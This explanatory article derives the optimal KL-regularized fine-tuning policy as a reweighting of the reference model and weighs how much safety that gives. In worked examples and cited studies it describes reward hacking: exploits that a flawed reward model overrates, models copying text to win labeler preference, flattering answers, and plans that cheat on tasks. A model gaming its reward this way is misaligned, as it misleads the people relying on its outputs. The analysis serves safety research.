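# KL-regularized optimal policies as reweightings of the reference model, and how much safety that gives

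## What are a reference model, a reward and a KL penalty?

Reinforcement learning fine-tunes a language model by raising the probability of outputs that score well on some reward. Many training recipes also subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed model, called the reference model. The best possible result under this combined objective is the reference model's own distribution with each output's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. An output with zero probability under the reference model therefore stays at zero. This would rule out harmful outputs if the reference model gave them zero probability, but a language model rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, describes token probabilities as usually nonzero and the probabilities of whole sequences as sometimes astronomically small.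 How much protection remains when a harmful output is improbable but possible is an open question.

### The policy and the reference

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The version of OpenAI's GPT-2 that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained had 50,257 of them. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole output is the product of these numbers. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.09. (Strictly there is one more factor, the probability that the text stops there.)

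These products shrink quickly as the text gets longer. An ordinary 24-token sentence whose tokens each have probability 0.3 has a probability of about 3 in 10 trillion. Any particular paragraph is very improbable, even a harmless one, so it usually makes more sense to consider the total probability of a class of outputs than the probability of one string.

In reinforcement learning, a language model is called a policy, written π, which gives a probability distribution over outputs y for a prompt x. In a game or a robotics task, a policy chooses many actions, and the environment responds after each. The usual setup for language models is simpler, because each episode has only one prompt and one completion, and the completion gets a single reward (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

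The reference model, π_ref, is a second language model whose weights stay fixed. The model being trained typically starts as a copy of it, so the penalty is zero at the first step. Lambert gives the instruction-tuned model (one already trained on example requests and answers) as the most common choice of reference and an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint as another, while *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes the base model, the one before any fine-tuning, as a frequent but optional choice. The choice matters for safety because a base model imitates web text of every kind, so staying close to it gives a different safety assurance from staying close to a model already trained on selected answers.

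### The reward

A reward assigns a number r(x, y) to each prompt x and output y. It can come from a reward model, a separate network trained on human judgments. Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers an excerpt from a book and four possible continuations, and asked which was best. They then trained a reward model to predict the labelers' choices. It gives each continuation a score, and the predicted probability that a continuation is picked is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all four. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to train for positive sentiment or vivid description.

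The reward can also come from a program. In the mathematics experiments in *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), a checker extracts the final answer from the model's solution and gives 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the objective has the same form in both cases and only the source of the reward differs, so whatever follows from the objective alone holds for both.

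Both kinds of reward are proxies for the true utility that the designers care about, such as good summaries, sound proofs or harmless advice. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a reward model is always a proxy, because it can only fit human feedback imperfectly and a policy can learn to exploit inputs that the reward model scores too highly.

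The summarization experiments of Ziegler and colleagues show how wide the gap between the proxy and the intended goal can get without anyone cheating. The researchers told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but said nothing about copying. After 60,000 labels, the trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. By the proxy of labeler preference, it still beat human-written reference summaries in 96% of comparisons on the Reddit posts and 84% on the news articles. The researchers called it a "smart copier" and suspected that some labelers checked for copying because that was a quick way to confirm accuracy.

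Replacing the labelers with an automatic checker still leaves a gap between the reward and the intended behavior. If the program checks only the final answer, a solution that reaches the right number by invalid steps gets the full reward.

### The KL divergence

To penalize distance from the reference, training needs a measure of distance. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

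KL(π‖π_ref) = the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72 in probability.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible outputs, A and B. The reference gives A probability 0.9 and B probability 0.1, and the trained policy gives each 0.5. The log-ratio is ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 for A and ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 for B. The policy produces each output half the time, so the KL divergence is 0.5 × (−0.59) + 0.5 × 1.61, or about 0.51 nats. The term for A is negative because A is less likely under the policy than it was under the reference. Although single outputs can have negative log-ratios, the true average is never below zero (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*).

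A policy that always produces B has a divergence of ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats, also called the surprisal of B under the reference. A policy that never produces B has a divergence of ln(1/0.9) = 0.11 nats. Making this one-in-ten behavior certain therefore produces over twenty times as much divergence as removing it. If the reference gave B probability zero, any policy that ever produced B would have an infinite divergence. In this sense, Shah and colleagues describe the penalty as designed to keep the policy within the reference's support, the set of outputs to which the reference gives probability above zero.

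The order of the two models matters because the average is taken over the policy's own outputs. The KL divergence is therefore large for a policy that often produces outputs the reference model rarely would, and small for one that has only stopped producing some of the reference model's outputs.

### The objective

Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where E[r] is the average reward over the policy's outputs and β, the penalty coefficient, is a positive number that the designers choose.

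Without the KL penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or share it among several if they tied. Korbak and colleagues stress that even a perfect reward would cause this collapse, leaving a model that repeats its single best sentence. In practice, the reward is also flawed. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model for positive sentiment without the penalty, it produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

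The coefficient β is the amount of extra reward needed to offset one nat of divergence. We can compare three policies in the earlier example, giving B a reward of 1 and A a reward of 0.

| Policy | Average reward | KL (nats) | Objective at β = 0.5 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference (B 10% of the time) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Even split | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
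| Always B | 1.00 | 2.30 | −0.15 | 0.77 |

At β = 0.5, the even split scores best of the three, and always producing B scores worse than not training at all. At β = 0.1, always producing B scores best by a wide margin. The reference and the reward are the same in both columns, so how far the policy moves depends heavily on the choice of β, and a smaller β means stronger optimization.

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, borrowed the KL penalty from a branch of control theory to fine-tune networks that wrote melodies and molecular formulas, on the grounds that hand-crafted rewards often "cannot be fully trusted". Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied it to dialogue models, and Ziegler and colleagues combined it with a large pretrained language model and a reward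 model trained on human choices. According to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), some recent RLVR methods omit the penalty, while other work finds it useful.

During training, Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to each sampled output by replacing its reward r with r − β·ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)], which averages out to the objective above. The logarithm splits into two terms, which Jaques and colleagues interpreted separately in their dialogue work. The term containing π_ref favors outputs that were already probable under the reference model, and the term containing π favors variety. Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores were valid. They needed it to keep the text coherent too, since they had asked labelers only about style.

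A bug in the same project showed that the penalty can keep text fluent without keeping its content acceptable. A code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so training still pulled the model toward natural language but also pushed it toward whatever labelers rated lowest. Labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and while the researchers slept, the model learned to produce only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

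### From tokens to whole outputs

The probability of an output is a product over tokens, so the log-ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities for an output is a sum over tokens. The average of this sum over outputs drawn from the policy is the KL divergence for whole outputs. It equals the expected sum of the KL divergences between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, given the text the policy has written so far. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) gives a short proof for texts of fixed length.

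This makes a divergence in nats hard to interpret without the length of the text. In their sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 10 nats on 24-token continuations, or about 0.42 nats per token. At that divergence, each token is on (geometric) average about 1.5 times as probable under the trained policy as under the reference. Over the whole continuation, this compounds to a factor of e^10, or roughly 22,000. The same 10 nats over a 1,000-token answer would be 0.01 nats per token.

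The total divergence also doesn't show where in the output the change occurred. Suppose the reference model begins its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 99.9% of the time. A policy that never refuses, but whose replies follow the same distribution as the reference's non-refusing replies, has a divergence of ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats, on that prompt. All of this divergence comes from the choice at the start of the reply not to refuse, and it is smaller than the divergence in the sentiment task, where the change was to make prose more cheerful.

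The set of possible strings is infinite, so training code estimates these sums by sampling outputs and averaging their log-ratios. Amini and colleagues warn that these estimates are so noisy that they are sometimes negative.

### Penalty or budget

The objective above penalizes KL divergence with a fixed coefficient β, and the resulting divergence depends on the trade-off between reward and penalty. With a KL budget, the designers instead cap the total divergence, and the policy maximizes reward within that cap. Lambert uses "KL budget" more loosely, to mean how far a training run can move the model from its starting point.

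Ziegler and colleagues used a fixed β for summarization (0.1 for news articles, 0.03 for Reddit posts). But runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training, raising it when the measured divergence was above a target and lowering it when it was below, by at most 2% per update. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing, 8 for a test with simulated labels and 10 for sentiment. This is close to setting a budget for divergence, although a target for the average is less strict than a cap.

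For any one reward function, a KL cap and a KL penalty can yield the same optimal policy, because a given cap corresponds to some value of β. They give different results when the reward changes while the cap and β stay fixed. In the two-output example, if the reward for B rises from 1 to 10 and β stays at 0.5, always producing B scores 10 − 1.15 = 8.85 and the even split scores 4.74, whereas before, always producing B scored lowest. Under a cap of 0.51 nats, the policy can still produce B at most half the time, whatever the reward. The divergence that a fixed penalty allows grows with the reward, so an error that gives a bad output an enormous reward also outweighs the penalty for producing it.

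A KL budget usually limits the average divergence over prompts, so it can allow a large divergence on a few of them. A policy with an average of 10 nats could match the reference model on 99 prompts out of 100 and diverge from it by 1,000 nats on the last.

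## Why is the best policy the reference reweighted by reward?

The two-output example compared only three policies, and none of them was the best one available. At β = 0.5 the best policy produces B 45% of the time and scores 0.2470, slightly ahead of the even split at 0.2446. At β = 0.1 it produces B 99.96% of the time. Both figures come from a formula for the exact optimum:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

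The best policy gives each output y the weight π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), which is its reference probability times an exponential of its reward. Dividing each weight by Z, the sum of the weights over all outputs, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0.5, A has weight 0.9 × e^0 = 0.9 and B has weight 0.1 × e^2 = 0.739, so Z is 1.639 and B's new probability is 0.739/1.639, or 45%. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) calls this distribution the "exponential tilt" of the reference.

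### The derivation

The proof takes a few lines of algebra and one inequality. For a fixed prompt, the objective is a single average over the policy's outputs:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), we can take −β outside the sum and move the reward inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β))]

The denominator inside the logarithm equals Z·π*(y), by the definition of π*. Z is the same for every output, so ln Z comes out of the average unchanged:

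J(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this derivation in full. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the same identity for whole rollouts (everything that happens in one episode).

The divergence in the last line is measured from π*, whereas the penalty in the original objective is measured from π_ref. Z depends on the reference, the reward and β, but not on the policy, so training can raise the objective only by shrinking KL(π‖π*).

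A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. This is Gibbs' inequality, and it follows from the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = π*(y)/π(y) and averaging over the policy's outputs gives

−KL(π‖π*) = Σ π(y)·ln[π*(y)/π(y)] ≤ Σ π*(y) − Σ π(y) ≤ 0

where the sums run over the outputs that π can produce. The highest possible value of the objective is therefore β·ln Z, and π* is the only distribution that reaches it.

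The same formula also follows from calculus. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) differentiates the objective with respect to each output's probability, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the total at 1. At the optimum, the penalized reward r(y) − β·ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] must be the same for every output. If one output had a higher penalized reward than another, shifting a little probability towards it would improve the objective. A zero derivative doesn't by itself prove that the result is a maximum, but the penalty also makes the objective strongly concave, so the result is the only maximum. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, use this strong concavity as a lemma in their convergence argument.

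The identity also implies that any policy's score falls short of β·ln Z by exactly β·KL(π‖π*). *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) therefore recommends reward minus KL penalty as a measure for comparing training methods. For the same reference, reward and β, the method with the higher score produces a policy closer to π*. The score doesn't show how close, because Z is usually too hard to compute.

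### Conditions

The derivation lets the policy be any probability distribution over outputs. A real network has a fixed architecture and a finite number of weights, so it may be unable to represent π*, as Korbak and colleagues point out. The identity still holds for every policy the network can represent, so the best of these is the one with the smallest KL(π‖π*), which may not have the exact form of the formula.

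Each prompt has its own Z and its own π*. Training averages the objective over prompts. The derivation lets the policy choose its distribution for each prompt separately, so the average is highest when the objective for each prompt is highest. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the optimum doesn't change if you add to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt. If a reward model scores all answers to one prompt five points too high, every weight for that prompt is multiplied by e^(5/β). Z is multiplied by the same factor, so the error cancels, and only reward differences between answers to the same prompt affect the optimum. The result covers only prompts that occur in training. The objective doesn't constrain the policy on other prompts, where the policy's behavior depends on how the network generalizes.

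Z must also be finite, a condition that *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) makes explicit. Z can be infinite because there are infinitely many possible strings. If no output scores above R, Z is at most e^(R/β), so any reward with a maximum value meets the condition, including a checker that gives 0 or 1. An unbounded reward can violate it if the rewards of rare outputs grow fast enough to outweigh their falling probabilities, and then the objective has no optimum of this form.

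### The support result and the odds rule

An output with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under the optimal policy, since the formula multiplies that zero by a finite number. The same holds for policies far from optimal, because a policy that ever produces such an output has infinite KL divergence from the reference, which no finite average reward can offset. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan state that a method whose target is a tilt of a frozen reference can only preserve or reweight modes (clusters of similar outputs) that the reference already has.

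If the reference gives an output positive probability and the output's reward is finite, the optimal policy also gives it positive probability. A low reward therefore makes a bad output less likely but not impossible. Only a reward of minus infinity reduces its probability to zero. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word. The target distribution gives probability zero to every string that contains a curse word and keeps the relative probabilities of all other strings the same.

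The KL penalty can cause problems in practice even before the reference probability reaches zero and the penalty becomes infinite. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports an experiment outside language modeling, with a reference policy learned from demonstrations. The researchers held the reference's average action at a level that earned 60% of the best possible performance and varied only how widely its actions spread around that average. As the spread shrank towards zero, the KL terms and gradients exploded, training became unstable, and returns worsened.

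For outputs that the reference can produce, the formula gives a simple rule. Dividing π*(a) by π*(b) cancels Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Relative to the reference, the log-odds of a against b shift by their reward difference divided by β. A one-point reward advantage multiplies the odds by 2.7 at β = 1, by 7.4 at β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and a value of β means little without the scale of the reward.

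The optimal policy keeps the reference's relative odds between any two outputs with equal rewards. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) extends this to all outputs that earn the same reward, showing that the optimal policy keeps the reference's distribution among them. Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the reference gets a problem right 1% of the time, and one in ten of its correct answers rests on invalid steps. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy is right 99.6% of the time, and one in ten of its correct answers still rests on invalid steps. Correct answers with invalid steps have therefore gone from 0.1% to about 10% of all outputs, even though optimization has not favored them over correct answers with valid steps.

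The same rule limits diversity. If the reference uses one correct method a hundred times as often as another, so does the optimal policy. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that in common settings, such as a small β or equal verifiable rewards, the target distribution itself tends to concentrate its probability. If so, a policy can lose variety even when training succeeds in reaching the optimum.

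### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has four possible outputs. The reference model usually writes a good answer and sometimes a poor one. Once in 10,000 samples it writes an exploit, a bad answer that the reward model wrongly scores above the good one. It never writes the fourth output, which the reward model would score at 1,000.

| Output | Reward | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
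| Good answer | 1 | 90% | 96.0% | 97.9% | 29.0% |
| Poor answer | 0 | 9.99% | 3.9% | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| Exploit | 3 | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.59% | 71.0% |
| Never written | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Z* | | | 2.55 | 6.79 | 461 |
| *KL from the reference (nats)* | | | 0.03 | 0.08 | 5.96 |

At β = 1 and β = 0.5, optimization shifts probability from the poor answer to the good one, as the designers want. The exploit stays below 1%, although at β = 0.5 it is already 59 times as common as in the reference. At β = 0.2, it becomes the most common answer.

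The odds rule can be used to calculate where the change happens. Under the reference, the good answer is 9,000 times as likely as the exploit, a difference of 9.1 nats in log-odds. The exploit's two-point advantage in reward shifts the log-odds by 2/β nats in its favor, so it becomes more likely than the good answer when β falls below about 0.22. The switch is fairly abrupt. The exploit has 8% of the probability at β = 0.3, 71% at β = 0.2 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1. A designer who lowered β from 1 to 0.5 and saw only improvement would have had little warning of this switch.

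We can check the last column against the condition from the calculus proof, which requires reward minus penalty to be the same for every answer. The exploit is about 7,100 times as probable as under the reference, so its penalty is 0.2 × ln 7,100 = 1.77, which leaves 3 − 1.77 = 1.23. The good and poor answers are less probable than under the reference, so their penalties are negative and add to their rewards, giving 1 + 0.23 = 1.23 and 0 + 1.23 = 1.23. This common value is β·ln Z, the score of the optimal policy.

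The fourth output stays at zero in every column, despite its reward of 1000, because the reference gives it a probability of exactly zero. If the reference gave it a probability of 10^−100 instead, its weight at β = 1 would be 10^−100 × e^1000, or about 10^334, and the optimal policy would almost always produce it.

The result also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives a different optimum for a penalty with the two models swapped, KL(π_ref‖π). This penalty averages over the reference's outputs, so it is infinite when the policy gives zero probability to something the reference can write, but it does not directly penalize adding something the reference never writes. In the four-output example at β = 1, the optimum under the swapped penalty gives the fourth output about 99.9% of the probability and spreads the remaining 0.1% over the other three.

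One can also sample from π* without training anything, by drawing outputs from the reference and keeping each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward among outputs the reference can write. The kept outputs follow π* exactly, and all of them were written by the reference. At β = 0.2, this procedure keeps every exploit but only about one in 22,000 good answers, and it needs around 7,100 draws on average for each output it keeps.

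*Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method to choose answers to mathematics and coding problems. Computing Z exactly would require summing over infinitely many strings, so the method samples a limited number of answers and weights each by its acceptance probability, using the highest score in the sample in place of the true maximum.

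### Token by token

A language model doesn't choose a whole output at once, so the formula needs a version for single tokens. Let s be the text written so far and define its soft value as

V(s) = β · ln E_ref[exp(r(y)/β) | s]

where the average is over the ways in which the reference would finish the text. For a finished output, V is simply the reward. Before the first token it is β·ln Z, which Rafailov and colleagues call the soft value function of the reference policy. The optimal probability of the next token a is then

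π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp((V(sa) − V(s))/β)

where sa is the text with a added. Each token's probability rises or falls with the change in soft value that it brings. Multiplying these factors along a whole output makes all the intermediate values cancel, and what remains is exp((r(y) − β·ln Z)/β), the factor in the original formula. The values can be computed backwards from the end of the text, because

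V(s) = β · ln Σ π_ref(a | s) · exp(V(sa)/β)

with the sum running over all possible next tokens.

A soft value gives more weight to high rewards than an ordinary average does. Suppose that in the four-output example the good answer begins with token A, and the poor answer and the exploit both begin with token B. The reference chooses B 10% of the time and, after B, writes the exploit once in a thousand times. The average reward after B is only 0.003, but at β = 0.2 its soft value is 1.62, compared with 1 for A. The optimal policy therefore chooses B 71% of the time and then writes the exploit 99.97% of the time.

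The soft value approaches the average, 0.003, as β grows, and the highest reward the reference could still reach, 3, as β shrinks. With a small β, the optimal policy therefore raises the probability of harmless-looking early tokens because they occasionally lead to high reward. The support result also holds at every step, so if the reference gives a token zero probability after a given text, the optimal policy does too.

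### When an environment replies

So far we have assumed that the policy writes all the text. An agent also receives text it didn't write, such as search results, error messages or a user's answers, and some of these replies are random. The policy and the reference face the same environment, so the probabilities of its replies cancel in the log-ratio, and the KL penalty counts only the policy's own tokens.

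The formula for whole outputs then needs a correction, because reweighting entire rollouts by exp(r/β) would raise the probability of lucky replies as well as good actions, and the policy controls only the actions. The identity J = β·ln Z − β·KL still holds for rollouts, but in general no policy can bring the KL to zero, so β·ln Z is an upper bound on J that training can't reach.

The correct solution treats the two kinds of step differently. At the policy's own tokens, the soft value follows the log-of-exponentials rule above. At the environment's replies, it is the ordinary average over what the environment might return. The optimal policy is still the reference reweighted at each step:

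π*(a | h) = π_ref(a | h) · exp((Q(h, a) − V(h))/β)

where h is everything written so far by either side, and Q(h, a) is the average soft value after action a, taken over the possible replies.

Suppose an agent can choose a safe action that always gives a reward of 1, or a gamble that gives 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. The reference policy picks each half the time, and β = 1. The gamble's expected reward is 0.1, so the optimal policy picks it 29% of the time. Reweighting whole rollouts instead would give the rare win a weight of e^10 and the gamble 99% of the probability, which would be right only if the agent could choose whether it won.

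The support result now holds only for individual actions. If the reference would never take an action in a given situation, the optimal policy never takes it there either, whatever the environment does. This doesn't protect against harmful outcomes that follow from actions the reference does take. The odds rule for complete outputs fails, because the probability of a particular ending now also depends on the environment's replies.

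### Where the formula comes from

The mathematics is much older than language models. In statistical mechanics, the Gibbs distribution gives each state at a fixed temperature a probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). It has the lowest free energy of all distributions, where free energy is average energy minus temperature times entropy. The Gibbs distribution becomes the reweighted reference when the energy is minus the reward, the temperature is β, and the reference gives each state its starting weight. In the 1970s, Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan proved a general version in their work on the probabilities of rare events. For a distribution P and a function f, they showed that ln E_P[e^f] is the highest value that E_Q[f] − KL(Q‖P) can approach over all distributions Q. Setting P = π_ref and f = r/β and multiplying by β gives β·ln Z as the best possible score.

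Emanuel Todorov brought the idea into control theory in 2006. He penalized a controller for the KL divergence between the system's behavior with and without control, and found that the best controlled behavior is the uncontrolled behavior reweighted by an exponential of future value. The recursion for soft values then becomes linear in exp(V/β), which makes it far easier to solve. In Todorov's setting, the controller changes the next-state probabilities directly, so the problem of lucky replies doesn't arise.

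Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2012) treated optimal control as inference in a probabilistic model. Sergey Levine's 2018 review covers the wider framework, known as control as inference. Korbak and colleagues use this framework to derive the language-model objective, treating the reference as a Bayesian prior and the reward as evidence. Within reinforcement learning, *EMA Policy Gradient* credits the formula to Peters and colleagues (2010), Schulman and colleagues (2017) and Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2018).

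Its best-known use in language models is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced as a way to train on human preferences without a separate reward model. They solved the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β·ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β·ln Z

The Bradley-Terry model, the standard model of preferences, assumes that the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. For two answers to the same prompt, the unknown ln Z cancels in this difference. The predicted preference then depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference give the two answers, so one can fit the policy directly to human choices.

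This link also shows roughly how much the optimal policy shifts the reference's odds. If people prefer answer a to answer b 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 and the reward difference is ln 9. By the odds rule, the optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds of a against b by 9^(1/β). At β = 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization, the factor is 81. At β = 0.1, their default, it is 9^10, or about 3.5 billion.

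"Direct Preference Optimization" compares DPO with PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for this objective, on a sentiment task with a known true reward. DPO earned more reward for the same KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Since both methods aim at the same π*, PPO must have stopped short of the best achievable trade-off.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that DPO can represent any reward function, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The theorem assumes that the reference gives every answer a positive probability, in which case the support result rules out no answers. It needs this assumption because the log-ratio in the reward formula is undefined wherever the reference is zero.

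## Why would staying close to the reference be safer?

If the support result rules out nothing, the case for the KL penalty has to rest on the idea that a policy close to a well-behaved reference should mostly behave well too. Researchers have given quite different reasons for expecting this, which depend on different assumptions.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. More generally, Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways this happens. In one of them, extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range, where people have checked it, but not at extreme values. For example, among answers of 50 to 500 words, the longer ones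 might be more thorough on average. A reward model that learned from these answers to reward length could give its highest score to a 50,000-word answer, even though that is far longer than readers want.

Training corrects most of a reward model's large errors on outputs similar to those that labelers judged. Its scores for very different outputs are extrapolations. Some are far too high, and optimizing for high scores tends to find the outputs that receive them. A policy close to the reference mostly writes the kind of output that labelers saw, so the penalty keeps optimization to outputs that the reward model scores fairly accurately. This assumes that the labeled outputs came from the reference or a similar model.

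The penalty also affects how the policy gets its reward. Suppose proxy score and true quality are jointly normal across the reference's outputs, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Reweighting by exp(r/β) raises the average score by 1/β and the average quality by 0.5/β, with a divergence of 1/(2β²) nats. At β = 1/3, the score rises by 3 standard deviations and quality by 1.5, and the divergence is 4.5 nats. A policy could instead raise the score by the same amount with no gain in quality, by changing only the features that the reward model measures. Its divergence would be at least 6 nats, because it breaks a correlation that holds in the reference. The penalty therefore favors getting reward in the ways that outputs usually get it under the reference.

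In this model, quality keeps rising however small β gets, because the correlation holds at every score by assumption. Extremal Goodhart is the failure of that assumption, and experiments find that true quality eventually falls as optimization continues. The KL divergence doesn't show when a policy has reached that point. For the sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues collected about 5,000 comparisons covering 20,000 continuations and set a KL target of 10 nats. A policy can reach 10 nats by writing only a class of outputs that the reference writes about once in 22,000 samples. If all 20,000 continuations had come from the reference, labelers would have seen about one example of that class. But a policy can also reach 10 nats by slightly changing each token's distribution, which leaves text much like what the labelers saw.

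### Unexpected plans and moving reward models

*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a forum discussion, applies the case for closeness to strategies that designers didn't foresee. Suppose training has taught a model that carrying a grandmother out of a burning building by the front door is good and leaving her inside is bad. If each update changes the policy only a little, the model will generally not blow up the building to get her out faster, even if the predicted reward is high, unless similar strategies have worked before. The post claims only that small updates make such failures less likely, not impossible.

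A reply in the same discussion objects that the penalty works mostly at the level of sentences, so it stops the model from writing gibberish but not from writing long, beautiful paragraphs whose natural conclusion is to cheat on the task. The formula partly supports this objection. If a bad plan needs only one unusual choice followed by ordinary prose, the divergence comes almost entirely from that choice, as in the earlier example of a policy that never refuses, whose divergence was 6.9 nats. But the KL divergence counts improbable plans as well as improbable wording. If the reference would adopt a plan once in a billion samples, a policy that always adopts it has a divergence of at least 20.7 nats, however natural the text looks. How well the penalty restrains plans therefore depends on how improbable they are under the reference.

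A related problem, raised in the original post, is that the penalty limits changes in actions, while designers want to limit changes in outcomes. Paying an invoice to one account number and paying it to another may be about equally probable as text but have very different results.

Staying close to the reference can also leave time to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF* (2024) describes a method that pauses policy training, fine-tunes the reward model on the existing human preference pairs most similar to the policy's current responses, and then resumes training. It can repeat this cycle several times. Because the method reuses old comparisons, it can't help much if the policy has moved to a kind of output they don't cover.

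If the reward model is kept up to date in this way, how far the policy has moved since the last reward model update matters more than its total distance from the original reference. Methods that limit the size of each step can therefore serve the same purpose without a fixed reference. Lambert reports in his course slides that regularization, which training for reasoning models often dropped, is returning in forms that limit drift from the model that generated the training samples.

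### The reference as a prior

Korbak and colleagues justify the penalty differently, by interpreting π* as a Bayesian posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and renormalizes. The formula for π* has the same form, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood.

Suppose the reward for an output is the logarithm of the probability that a rater would accept it. At β = 1, exp(r/β) is that probability, and π* is exactly the distribution of the reference's outputs given that the rater accepts. Any reward with a maximum value fits this description after you subtract the maximum, which doesn't change the optimal policy.

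A smaller β gives the same evidence more weight, because exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, the update is the same as if ten independent raters had all accepted the output. Suppose the reference gives a candid answer 99% of the time and a flattering one 1% of the time, and raters are slightly more likely to accept the flattering answer.

| Answer | Chance that a rater accepts it | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
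|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 80% | 99% | 98.8% | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Flattering | 99% | 1% | 1.2% | 7.8% | 99.8% |

The policy hardly changes with one acceptance as evidence, but it almost always flatters with fifty. *Interactions with other approaches*, by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, similarly says that a strong penalty gives a modest update, while no penalty gives an infinite one, which treats the reward as absolute truth. One reader wondered whether the weak penalties common in practice amount to updating on a pretend dataset with 50 copies of each example. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* gives β = 0.05 as the current setting in open-instruct, an open-source training library. That would mean 20 copies if the rewards were log-probabilities.

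Repeated evidence deserves this much weight only if each repetition adds information. Acceptance by ten independent raters is good evidence for an answer, but raising one reward model's score to the tenth power also magnifies any error in that score. Even one acceptance can be weak evidence. Korbak and colleagues cite two large projects in which labelers agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time.

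The Bayesian reading also separates two problems, which Korbak and colleagues call modelling and inference. Modelling means choosing the target distribution, through the reference, the reward and β. Inference means producing samples from that target, either by training a network or by filtering the reference's outputs. A bad result can therefore come from a target that favors bad outputs or from training that missed a good target. For small problems, we can tell which by sampling from π* with the accept-or-reject procedure and inspecting the samples. The support result and the odds rule are both about the target, so neither protects against failures of inference.

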